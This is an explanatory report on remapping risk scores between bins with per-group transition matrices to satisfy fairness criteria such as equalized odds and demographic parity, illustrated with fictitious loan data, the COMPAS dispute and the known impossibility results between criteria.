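# Remapping scores between bins to meet group fairness constraints

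## Scores, bins and group fairness criteria

Lenders, courts and websites sort people by scores from statistical models. A score usually estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, commit another offence or click on an advertisement. Scores often run higher in one demographic group than in another, and group fairness criteria limit how they may differ between groups. A transition matrix is a table of probabilities for moving people from one range of scores to another. A developer can give each group its own table and choose the probabilities so that the new scores meet such a criterion. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) prefer this method to building fairness into training, partly because it can be applied to any finished model and because a single row of the table shows a person's chances of moving up or down.

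### A loan example

In this fictitious example, a lender's model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that they will repay. Repayment is the positive outcome and default is the negative one. The lender sorts 400 past borrowers, 200 from group A and 200 from group B, into three bins by score. A bin is an interval of scores, and the lender treats everyone in it alike, here by giving them all the bin's average score.

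| Bin | Score | Group A: borrowers | Group A: repaid | Group B: borrowers | Group B: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 75 | 15 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 110 | 66 | 75 | 45 |
| High | 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| All | | 200 | 120 | 200 | 100 |

Working with bins loses little generality, because a finely graded score can be treated as a case with many bins. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines any risk assessment as a set of bins in which everyone in the same bin gets the same score.

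The base rate of a group is the share of its members with a positive outcome, which is 60% in group A and 50% in group B. A score is calibrated if, among people with score p, a share p have a positive outcome. The lender's score is calibrated within each group. In the low bin, 6 of 30 borrowers in group A and 15 of 75 in group B repaid, which matches the bin's score of 0.2 in both groups. The repayment shares in the other two bins also match their scores in both groups. Calibration describes the bin as a whole, and the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns against reading the score as a statement about any one person in it.

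The lender turns scores into decisions by picking a cutoff and accepting everyone at or above it. The true positive rate is the share of people with positive outcomes whom the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people with negative outcomes whom it accepts. A strict cutoff that accepts only the high bin gives group A a true positive rate of 48/120, or 40%, and a false positive rate of 12/80, or 15%. In group B the rates are 40% and 10%. A lenient cutoff that also accepts the middle bin raises the rates to 95% and 70% in group A, and to 85% and 40% in group B.

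The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC here is 0.69 in group A and 0.76 in group B, so the score ranks group B's borrowers better even though it is equally well calibrated for both groups.

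The outcome labelled "positive" can be a bad one. A model that predicts default or crime usually counts that outcome as the positive, so a false positive harms the person instead of benefiting them.

### Four criteria for a whole score

Write S for the score, Y for the outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and G for the group.

Demographic parity holds when the distribution of scores is the same in every group, that is, P(S = s | G = A) = P(S = s | G = B) for every score s. The lender's score violates this condition because group A has 15% of its members in the low bin, 55% in the middle and 30% in the high bin, while group B has 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. With only two bins, refuse and accept, the acceptance rate determines the whole distribution, so demographic parity reduces to its familiar form of equal acceptance rates.

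Demographic parity is defined without reference to the outcome Y, and the standard criticisms stem from this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They add that a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ. The case for demographic parity is strongest where all groups have an equal claim to a benefit, or where distributing it to them in equal proportion is a legal goal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks it suits hiring and admissions but finds it hard to motivate for predictions of crime.

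Equalized odds requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every group among people with positive outcomes, and also among people with negative outcomes: P(S = s | Y = y, G = A) = P(S = s | Y = y, G = B) for every s and for y = 0 and 1. The lender's score fails this criterion too. Among repayers, group A splits 5%, 55%, 40% across the three bins, while group B splits 15%, 45%, 40%. Among defaulters, the splits are 30%, 55%, 15% for group A and 60%, 30%, 10% for group B. With two bins, equalized odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. With more bins, it means that the groups' ROC curves coincide and that each cutoff gives the same point on every curve.

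A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues count as a major advantage over demographic parity. Critics reply that the best available score is rarely perfect and will generally have unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing them means predicting worse for some group than the lender could. The usual defence is that errors will harm somebody, and the harm should not fall on one group more than another. Both sides assume that the recorded outcome measures merit fairly. If the record reflects past injustice, equalized odds does little good.

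Equal opportunity applies the equalized odds condition only to people with positive outcomes. With two bins, it requires equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, for example, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, but the chance for people who would default can differ between groups.

Predictive rate parity conditions on the score rather than the outcome. People with the same score must have the same rate of positive outcomes in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B). Any score that is calibrated in each group satisfies this, including the lender's. Conversely, a score that satisfies it can be made calibrated by relabelling each score with the rate of positive outcomes observed at that score. With two bins, the groups must have the same repayment rate among applicants the lender accepts, and also among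 those it refuses. Kleinberg and colleagues argue for the criterion because, if a score of 0.6 meant different things in the two groups, whoever used it would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. However, ordinary training often achieves predictive rate parity approximately, provided the model can detect group membership, so imposing it may change very little.

The names of these criteria vary in the literature. *Classification* calls demographic parity "independence", equalized odds "separation" and predictive rate parity "sufficiency", while Chouldechova uses "calibration" for what this report calls predictive rate parity.

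The choice of criterion can be expensive for a lender. Hardt and colleagues analyzed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group, for a hypothetical lender who profits from a loan only if the chance of default is below 18%. Using one cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants were much less likely to qualify than white applicants. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These figures assume yes-or-no decisions at the most profitable cutoffs. Applying a criterion to the whole score is stricter, so it cannot earn the same lender more.

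### Why the guarantee should cover every cutoff

At the strict cutoff, the lender in the example satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because 40% of repayers in each group get a loan. An auditor who checked only that cutoff would pass the model. If the lender then relaxes the cutoff to include the middle bin, 95% of repayers in group A qualify, compared with 85% in group B.

Such changes are routine. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020), by Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues at LinkedIn, notes that internet companies often choose the cutoff by live experiment, long after building the model, and that one system's scores may feed into another system before anyone sees a recommendation. In other settings, the score goes to a judge or a doctor, who may not apply a fixed cutoff.

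If the whole distribution of a score satisfies equalized odds, so does every decision made by applying a single cutoff to the score, or by any other rule that uses only the score. The same is true of demographic parity and equal opportunity. This guarantee no longer applies if the groups have different cutoffs, or if a later system combines the score with other information about the person, such as income.

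*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls the whole-score version strong demographic parity and measures departures from it by the gap in acceptance rates, averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. In the example, the gap is 22.5 percentage points for cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.6, 5 points between 0.6 and 0.8, and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.225 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.10. The paper proves that this average equals the smallest average distance by which one group's scores must move to match the other's. In the example, moving 45 people in group B from low to middle and 10 from middle to high gives a total movement of 45 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2 = 20, or an average of 0.10 across the group's 200 members.

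Predictive rate parity, by contrast, can hold at every score and still fail at a cutoff, as Chouldechova observes, because the mix of scores above the cutoff varies by group. At the lenient cutoff, 114 of 170 accepted borrowers in group A repaid (67.1%), against 85 of 125 in group B (68.0%). The gap is small here but can be larger. It cannot arise when the score takes only two values, because everyone above the cutoff then has the same score.

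### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is Northpointe's commercial tool for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), reported that it was biased against black defendants. The positive outcome here is a new offence. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants were labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants were labelled low risk.

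Northpointe responded with a different comparison, which showed that similar shares of the defendants labeled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own tables support this, with 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge of bias and found the score well calibrated across the two groups.

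ProPublica showed that the scores violated equalized odds, and the defenders showed that they roughly satisfied predictive rate parity. Moving the cutoff would not have resolved the dispute. Chouldechova found that error rates differed between black and white defendants across the range of cutoffs, while reoffending rates among high-risk defendants were similar for both groups at every cutoff from 4 upwards. The base rates in that data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and an imperfect score cannot satisfy both criteria when base rates differ.

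Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the shares of labelled defendants who reoffended but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction.

### Where to make the correction

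A developer who has chosen a criterion can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data to remove any trace of group membership from the features before a model is trained. In-processing adds a constraint or a penalty for disparity to the training. It can give the most accurate result because the model takes the criterion into account as it learns, but it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and Nandy and colleagues report that many such methods scale poorly to very large datasets. Post-processing, which includes transition matrices, transforms the scores of a finished model, usually by a different rule for each group. It is the only choice for someone who has bought a model and cannot retrain it. The common objection is that post-processing uses group membership openly, so two applicants with the same original score can face different odds because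 they belong to different groups.

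## How a transition matrix changes a group's scores

A transition matrix has one row for each old bin and one column for each new bin. The entry in row b and column b′, written T(b, b′), is the probability that a person in old bin b moves to new bin b′. Everyone must be placed in a new bin, so each row sums to 1. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of staying in the same bin, so a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere changes nothing.

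With three bins, one group's matrix might look like this:

| Old bin | To low | To middle | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A member of this group with a high score has an 80% chance of keeping it and a 20% chance of dropping to the middle bin. People in the middle bin never move.

### Counting people after the move

The number of people in a new bin is the sum of the arrivals from every old bin, including those who stayed:

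new count in b′ = Σ_b (old count in b) × T(b, b′)

To check equalized odds, a developer computes this sum twice for each group, once for people with positive outcomes and once for people with negative outcomes. Both sums use the same matrix. A lender does not know whether an applicant will repay when it scores them, so the random draw can depend only on the applicant's group and old bin.

The same rule holds for shares. Within a group,

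P(new bin = b′ | Y = y) = Σ_b P(old bin = b | Y = y) × T(b, b′).

Strictly, the last factor should be the probability of moving from b to b′ among people with outcome y. It equals T(b, b′) because the draw ignores the outcome. This holds however weak the original predictions are, as long as the draw uses only the group and the old bin. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, instead treat the equality as an assumption that fails when the original predictions are weak.

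The new counts are averages over the random draws. If 50 people each have a 20% chance of moving, 10 move on average, but 7 or 13 might move in a single run.

Papers differ on which index stands for the old bin, so anyone copying these formulas should check. Putzel and Lee put the old categories in the columns, so their columns sum to 1. Hsu and colleagues put the old bins in the rows, but their constraint (4b) has the wrong index. It reads Σ_b x_bb′ = 1 for every b′, where x_bb′ is their symbol for T(b, b′), and this makes the columns sum to 1. The sum should run over b′, because the total movement out of bin b must sum to 1, as they correctly explain below the constraint. The version published at NeurIPS has the same error.

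Code that implements the printed formula would rule out the matrix above, whose columns sum to 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8. It would also allow a matrix with rows (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which turns every 100 people in the low bin into 150 and every 100 in the middle bin into 50.

### A worked example

Suppose another lender has records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 in each of two groups. Repayment is again the positive outcome.

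| Bin | Group 1: repaid | Group 1: defaulted | Group 2: repaid | Group 2: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 300 | 20 | 360 |
| Middle | 150 | 150 | 110 | 330 |
| High | 300 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 250 | 750 |

The base rates are 50% in group 1 and 25% in group 2. The score separates repayers from defaulters better in group 1, where 60% of repayers are in the high bin and 60% of defaulters are in the low bin. In group 2, both figures are 48%.

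The lender leaves group 2 alone and applies the matrix above to group 1. Among group 1's repayers, the new counts are:

- low: 0.8 × 50 = 40
- middle: 0.2 × 50 + 150 + 0.2 × 300 = 220
- high: 0.8 × 300 = 240

The same sums for its defaulters give 240, 220 and 40. Equalized odds compares shares rather than counts, because the groups have different numbers of repayers and defaulters:

| | Low | Middle | High |
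|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 repayers, before | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Group 1 repayers, after | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Group 2 repayers | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Group 1 defaulters, before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Group 1 defaulters, after | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Group 2 defaulters | 48% | 44% | 8% |

Equalized odds now holds exactly. On average, 140 people each move one bin, 70 from low to middle and 70 from high to middle.

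Most of the people who move go in the wrong direction. Of the 70 who move up, 60 defaulted, and of the 70 who move down, 60 repaid. The matrix cannot separate defaulters from repayers within the high bin, so it moves people down at random from a bin in which six out of seven repaid. Equalized odds holds because group 1's score is now as uninformative as group 2's.

As long as group 2 stays as it is, no other matrix for group 1 will do. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of ending up in the low bin from the low, middle and high bins. To match group 2, group 1 needs 40 repayers and 240 defaulters there:

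50a + 150b + 300c = 40
300a + 150b + 50c = 240

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = c + 0.8. Substituting this into the first gives 150b + 350c = 0. Probabilities cannot be negative, so b and c are both 0, which makes a equal to 0.8. The same argument determines the high column, and the middle column follows because each row sums to 1.

The lender has many more solutions if it can move people in both groups. Nandy and colleagues point out that the equations for equalized odds always have infinitely many. Some are useless, such as putting everyone in the middle bin or assigning all 2,000 people to bins by the same lottery. A developer therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the solutions, such as moving as few people as possible.

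### Two bins: changing yes-or-no decisions

Hardt and colleagues developed the method for yes-or-no decisions, which amount to a score with two bins. For each of two groups, their procedure sets the probability that a finished classifier's yes stays a yes and the probability that its no becomes a yes. The developer needs past data on decisions, groups and outcomes to set these probabilities. Applying them then requires only the original decision and the person's group.

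Suppose the lender in the example approves everyone in the high bin and rejects everyone else. Group 1 then has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1, while group 2's rates are 0.48 and 0.08. If the lender keeps each approval in group 1 with probability 0.8 and changes no other decision, group 1's rates also fall to 0.48 and 0.08. Group 1's transition matrix has the rows (1, 0) for an original rejection and (0.2, 0.8) for an original approval.

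This means refusing 70 applicants whom the lender would otherwise have accepted. Of these, 60 would have repaid and 10 would not, so the lender's errors rise from 440 to 490 in 2,000 decisions.

### Overlapping ROC regions

The choice of probabilities has a simple geometry. Plot each group's decisions as a point on the same axes as the ROC curve, with the false positive rate first. Group 1 starts at (0.1, 0.6) and group 2 at (0.08, 0.48). If the lender accepts a share q₁ of a group's original yeses and a share q₀ of its original noes, then

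new true positive rate = q₁ × (old rate) + q₀ × (1 − old rate),

and the false positive rate follows the same formula.

Four choices mark the limits of what the lender can do with group 1:

- refusing everyone gives the point (0, 0)
- accepting everyone gives (1, 1)
- keeping every decision gives (0.1, 0.6)
- reversing every decision gives (0.9, 0.4)

These points are the corners of a parallelogram. By varying q₁ and q₀, the lender can reach every point inside it and none outside. Group 2 has its own parallelogram. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender has to choose a point that lies in both parallelograms.

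In the example, group 2's region lies inside group 1's. Group 2's corner at (0.08, 0.48) is on the edge of group 1's region, 80% of the way from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.6), so the lender can move group 1 to that point by keeping 80% of group 1's yeses. The lender cannot raise group 2 to (0.1, 0.6), because that point is outside group 2's region.

The best point in the overlap depends on what each error costs. Expected cost is a linear function of the two rates, so at least one corner always minimizes it. If both errors cost the same, the best corner is (0.08, 0.48). If lending to a defaulter costs more than 3.6 times as much as refusing a repayer, the best corner is (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone.

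For equal opportunity, the two groups' points only have to be at the same height.

A score with more than two bins gives each group an ROC curve instead of a single point. By choosing at random between two cutoffs, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The lender then approves everyone above both cutoffs, rejects everyone below both, and decides at random for those in between. Each group's useful region is therefore the area between the diagonal, where decisions are no better than guessing, and its ROC curve, with straight lines bridging any dents. The upper edge of the overlap between the groups' regions follows whichever group's bridged curve is lower at each false positive rate.

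So at every point, the lender can do only as well as the score does for the group for which it is least accurate. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to improve predictions for every group.

In the three-bin example, group 1's curve passes through (0.1, 0.6) at the strict cutoff and (0.4, 0.9) at the lenient one. Group 2's passes through (0.08, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.92), and is never above group 1's. The lender can match group 2 at the strict cutoff by accepting only 80% of group 1's high bin, and at the lenient cutoff by accepting 20% of group 1's low bin along with its two higher bins. The matrix uses these proportions, 0.8 and 0.2, to make both adjustments in a single new score.

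The earlier loan example with 400 borrowers is harder because the two groups' ROC curves cross. Group B's curve is higher at the strict cutoff, and group A's is higher at the lenient one. Remapping one group's scores can't reproduce every point on the other group's curve, so the lender would have to move people between bins in both groups.

How much accuracy the method loses depends on the size of the overlap. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, randomizing the output of a non-trivial classifier can always produce another non-trivial one that satisfies equalized odds. However, a classifier only has to do better than guessing to count as non-trivial. If the original classifier barely beats guessing in one group, the overlap is a narrow region along the diagonal, and the corrected decisions will barely beat guessing in any group.

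Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the original score is the best possible estimate of the outcome from the available features and group membership, no yes-or-no rule that satisfies equalized odds can do better than the best one derived from that score. If the score is only close to the best estimate, the derived rule is close to the best rule. This supports training a model for accuracy first and correcting it afterwards, but only when the model's scores are close to the best estimate.

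### From two bins to many

The four probabilities in Hardt and colleagues' method already form two small transition matrices, one for each group. But the method only outputs a yes or a no, even when its input is a score, so it could not have produced a corrected version of COMPAS's ten-point scale.

Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*, remove this limit. They give each group a "perturbation matrix" over any finite set of outputs and show that equalized odds is still a set of linear conditions on its entries. They also prove that a developer can find a nearly optimal matrix from a large enough sample of past cases, if a small gap between the groups is acceptable. To explain why they measure the gap as a ratio rather than a difference, they give the example of a system that searches 1% of minorities for weapons and nobody else. The difference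 is only one percentage point, but the ratio is infinite.

Nandy and colleagues applied the idea to continuous scores, which they cut into intervals. Their procedure draws a new interval for each item and then a new score within it. They prove that the resulting score satisfies equalized odds at every cutoff, including cutoffs inside an interval. Recommender systems need this stronger guarantee because they use scores to rank items rather than to accept or refuse them. The method also handles more than two outcomes, such as a reader liking, commenting on or sharing an article. For equal opportunity alone, they replace each score with its percentile among the positive cases in the same group, which requires no random draws.

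Later work kept the matrix but changed the conditions it must meet. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, look for a matrix that keeps scores calibrated while equalizing error rates at one chosen cutoff. Hsu and colleagues combine demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive rate parity in a single problem, with a tolerance for each, and limit how many people can leave a bin and how far they can move.

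Putzel and Lee replaced bins with classes, for models that choose among three or more. Each group's matrix gives the probabilities of changing one predicted class into another. The strictest of their criteria equalizes the rate of each specific mistake across groups. They illustrate why this matters with a model that predicts when an offender will reoffend. Predicting three years is a much worse error for someone who reoffends after one year than for someone who reoffends after two. Two groups could have the same overall error rate while one had far more of the serious errors.

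## Writing fairness criteria as constraints on the matrix

To compute the transition matrices, a developer has to write the fairness criterion as equations in the matrices' entries. For each group g, let T_g be its matrix, N_g its total number of members, and n_g(b) the number of its members in old bin b. A plus sign on a count limits it to people with positive outcomes, and a minus sign to people with negative outcomes.

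Demographic parity requires each new bin b′ to hold the same share of both groups:

Σ_b n₁(b) T₁(b, b′) / N₁ = Σ_b n₂(b) T₂(b, b′) / N₂

Equal opportunity is the same equation for people with positive outcomes:

Σ_b n₁⁺(b) T₁(b, b′) / N₁⁺ = Σ_b n₂⁺(b) T₂(b, b′) / N₂⁺

Equalized odds adds the matching equation for people with negative outcomes, with n⁻ and N⁻ in place of n⁺ and N⁺.

These equations are linear, because each term is a known number times a single unknown entry. Standard solvers handle linear problems with thousands of unknowns. To allow a tolerance ε, the developer replaces each equation with two inequalities that let its two sides differ by at most ε. With three or more groups, Hsu and colleagues write one set of constraints for every pair.

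Two groups and three bins give 18 unknown entries. The rule that rows sum to 1 leaves 12 of them free. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each remove two more, and equalized odds removes four. (Each set has one redundant equation, because a group's shares always add up to 1.)

A solution always exists, since putting everyone in the middle bin satisfies every equation above. Finding a solution is therefore no evidence that the new score is useful.

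Limits on movement between bins can rule out every solution. Suppose the lender with 2,000 past borrowers insists that at least 90% of each group's members in each bin stay there. At least 54% of group 1's defaulters would then remain in the low bin. Group 2's share could rise from 48% to at most 53.2%, so the lender could not satisfy equalized odds, which requires the two shares to be equal.

### Solving the example for the other linear criteria

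Group 1 has 350 people in the low bin, 300 in the middle and 350 in the high bin. Group 2 has 380, 440 and 180. To reach demographic parity, the lender can move 30 people in group 2 from low to middle and 170 from middle to high. Group 2's matrix then sends 7.9% of its low bin and 38.6% of its middle bin up one step.

Every solution needs at least 200 one-bin moves. Group 2 has 30 more people than group 1 below the boundary between low and middle, and 170 more below the boundary between middle and high. Each move across a boundary reduces the difference there by one person. The lender could also lower group 1's scores with the same number of moves.

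Equal opportunity requires only 90 moves. The lender moves 70 people in group 1 from the high bin to the middle bin and 20 people in group 2 from the middle bin to the low bin. In both groups, 10% of repayers are then in the low bin, 42% in the middle and 48% in the high bin. The distribution of defaulters still differs between the groups, with 60% of group 1's defaulters and 50% of group 2's in the low bin.

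The table below compares the solutions when the lender approves only the high bin. The equalized odds row is the earlier solution that leaves group 2's scores unchanged.

| Criterion | One-bin moves | Wrong decisions in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 440 |
| Equal opportunity | 90 | 490 |
| Equalized odds | 140 | 490 |
| Demographic parity, raising group 2 | 200 | 525 |
| Demographic parity, lowering group 1 | 200 | 561 |

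Raising group 2's approval rate and lowering group 1's satisfy demographic parity equally well, but they do different harm. The first means lending to about 128 more people who default, while the second means refusing about 146 people who would have repaid.

### Why predictive rate parity is not linear

Predictive rate parity compares the rates of positive outcomes within each new bin:

Σ_b n₁⁺(b) T₁(b, b′) / Σ_b n₁(b) T₁(b, b′) = Σ_b n₂⁺(b) T₂(b, b′) / Σ_b n₂(b) T₂(b, b′)

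The unknown entries now appear in the denominators too. Clearing the fractions multiplies entries of T₁ by entries of T₂, so the equation is not linear.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) gives the general reason why predictive rate parity is not linear. Linear criteria compare averages over sets of people that the classifier cannot affect, such as all repayers in group 1. Predictive rate parity compares averages over the people in a new bin, and the matrix determines who is in that bin.

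As a result, a mixture of two solutions may not be a solution. The score in the first loan example, with 400 borrowers, satisfies predictive rate parity. It would still satisfy it if the lender swapped the low and high bins in both groups, because the members of each bin would stay together. Giving each person in those two bins a 50% chance of being swapped mixes these two solutions and breaks parity. On average, the new low bin has 45 people in group A, of whom 27 repaid (60%), and 62.5 people in group B, of whom 27.5 repaid (44%).

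Linear solvers depend on the fact that linear constraints never behave this way. Hsu and colleagues therefore use an integer program, which the next section explains.

### Why the criteria conflict

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, in any group and any new bin,

odds of a positive outcome in the bin = base odds of the group × P(bin | Y = 1) / P(bin | Y = 0)

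The last factor is a likelihood ratio. Equalized odds makes it the same in both groups, so if the base odds differ, the odds in the bin must differ too.

In the running example, the base odds are 1 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 2. After the remap for equalized odds, group 1's odds are three times group 2's in every bin:

| New bin | Likelihood ratio | Group 1: share repaid | Group 2: share repaid |
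|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/6 | 14.3% | 5.3% |
| Middle | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| High | 6 | 85.7% | 66.7% |

The two exceptions are equal base rates across groups and perfect prediction, where every bin contains only positive or only negative outcomes.

Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. established this conflict independently. Chouldechova's version concerns a yes-or-no decision and is the formula above, rearranged to give the false positive rate. Kleinberg et al. proved a stronger result for calibrated scores, which requires only that the groups have the same average score y among positives and the same average score x among negatives. A calibrated score averages to the group's base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Two different base rates give two different lines, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect.

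Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other criteria when base rates differ. If demographic parity and predictive rate parity both held, the two groups would have the same share of members in each bin and the same rate of positives in each bin, so their base rates would be equal. If demographic parity and equalized odds both held with different base rates, every bin would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the score would carry no information about the outcome.

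The formula above applies to any bins, so the exact versions of Hsu and colleagues' criteria still conflict. Their method can combine the criteria only because it allows each one a tolerance. This contradicts their suggestion, in an appendix, that their definitions avoid the strict trade-off by counting people in bins instead of averaging scores.

The size of that tolerance depends on the gap in base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that this gap, multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome in either group, cannot exceed the combined departures from calibration and from equal average scores. In the running example, suppose each bin's score is its repayment rate within the person's own group. The average distance in group 1 is then 0.32, so the product is 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08. If group 1 keeps this accuracy and both groups' scores stay calibrated, the average score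 of repayers or of defaulters must differ by at least 0.08 between the groups.

Base rates can also change if people respond to how a system treats them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, equalize error rates by randomizing and then adjust the penalty or reward for each group until the groups behave alike. Both criteria then hold, but the same decision can carry a larger penalty in one group than in the other.

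### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cutoff

Calibration becomes linear if the developer fixes the value v(b′) of each new bin in advance:

Σ_b n_g⁺(b) T_g(b, b′) = v(b′) × Σ_b n_g(b) T_g(b, b′)

This is Kleinberg and colleagues' definition written for a transition matrix. Each equation involves only one group's matrix. If both groups satisfy their equations with the same values, predictive rate parity holds in every bin that both groups use.

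The values have to be achievable. A new bin is a mixture of old ones, so its rate of positives lies between the group's lowest and highest old rates. In the running example, that range is 14% to 86% in group 1 and 5% to 67% in group 2, so a high bin with a value of 0.8 would have to stay empty in group 2.

Reich and Vijaykumar combine this constraint with equal error rates at one chosen cutoff. They avoid the impossibility result by applying calibration to the score and equal error rates to the decision. The distribution of scores on either side of the cutoff can differ between groups.

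A crude version is easy to build for the running example. Take the approvals from the equalized odds solution, where the high bin gets a loan, and score everyone by the repayment rate among people in their group who received the same decision:

| Decision | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.86 (280 people) | 0.67 (180 people) |
| Refused | 0.36 (720 people) | 0.16 (820 people) |

The score is calibrated in both groups. A lender who approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above accepts 48% of repayers and 8% of defaulters in each group. But if the lender raises the cutoff to 0.7, nobody in group 2 gets a loan.

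The same reasoning gives Reich and Vijaykumar's feasibility condition. A calibrated score can produce a set of decisions at a given cutoff only if, in each group, the rate of positives is at least the cutoff among approved applicants and below it among refused ones. The condition is hardest to meet for approved applicants in the group with the lower base rate and for refused applicants in the other. Let o be the odds corresponding to the cutoff, and β_L and β_H the lower and higher base odds. The shared error rates must satisfy

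TPR / FPR ≥ o / β_L and (1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR) > β_H / o,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. They must also lie in the overlap of the two groups' ROC regions.

If the cutoff is not between the two base rates, a solution always exists, though it may be to approve everyone or refuse everyone. If the cutoff is between them, both groups' ROC curves must pass above the point where the two inequalities become equalities. For a cutoff of 0.4 in the running example, that point has a false positive rate of 0.25 and a true positive rate of 0.5. At that false positive rate, the curves reach 0.75 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2, so a solution exists. More informative features raise the curves and make the condition easier to satisfy.

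The full method first finds the feasible error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss. It then solves one linear program for each group to find the matrix with the smallest mean squared change in scores. If the exact cutoff is uncertain, the developer can forbid new scores in an interval around it, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on an American household survey, predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities throughout 2016. The groups were people with at most a secondary education and people with more. The hypothetical lender lost ten times as much from approving someone who would default as from refusing someone who would repay, which implies a cutoff of about 0.91. They equalized only the true positive rates in this test.

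| Method | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Equal true positive rates and calibration | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Sensitive features dropped | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Adding calibration did not leave the lender worse off, because the best equal rates already met the feasibility condition. The last row overstates the harm from removing only the sensitive features, because that model used just over 800 hand-picked financial and employment variables out of more than 2,000, and so also lost many features that were not sensitive.

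The method was also applied to COMPAS, where it removed the racial gaps in error rates at the usual high-risk cutoff and kept the scores calibrated.

### Calibrated scores with equal average errors

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, also keep scores calibrated but measure errors by average scores instead of assuming a cutoff. Their generalized false positive rate is the average score of people with negative outcomes, and their generalized false negative rate is 1 minus the average score of people with positive outcomes. When scores are calibrated, a group's base rate fixes the ratio between these rates, so a developer can equalize only one of them, or one weighted sum of both, across groups.

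Their method makes the score less informative for the group with the lower error by replacing the scores of randomly selected members with the group's base rate. In the first loan example, the generalized false negative rate is 0.34 in group A and 0.38 in group B. Giving everyone in group A the base rate of 0.6 would raise the group's generalized false negative rate to 0.40. To reach 0.38, the lender has to replace the scores of two thirds of group A, since (0.38 − 0.34) / (0.40 − 0.34) = 2/3.

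Closing a gap of four percentage points takes away the individual scores of two thirds of group A and widens the gap in generalized false positive rates from 13 points to 19. A better algorithm could not avoid this loss, because the method already finds the only pair of error rates that meets the constraints without also making predictions worse for group B. Pleiss and colleagues call the result unsatisfactory, especially in health care and criminal justice, where people would object to having information discarded at random.

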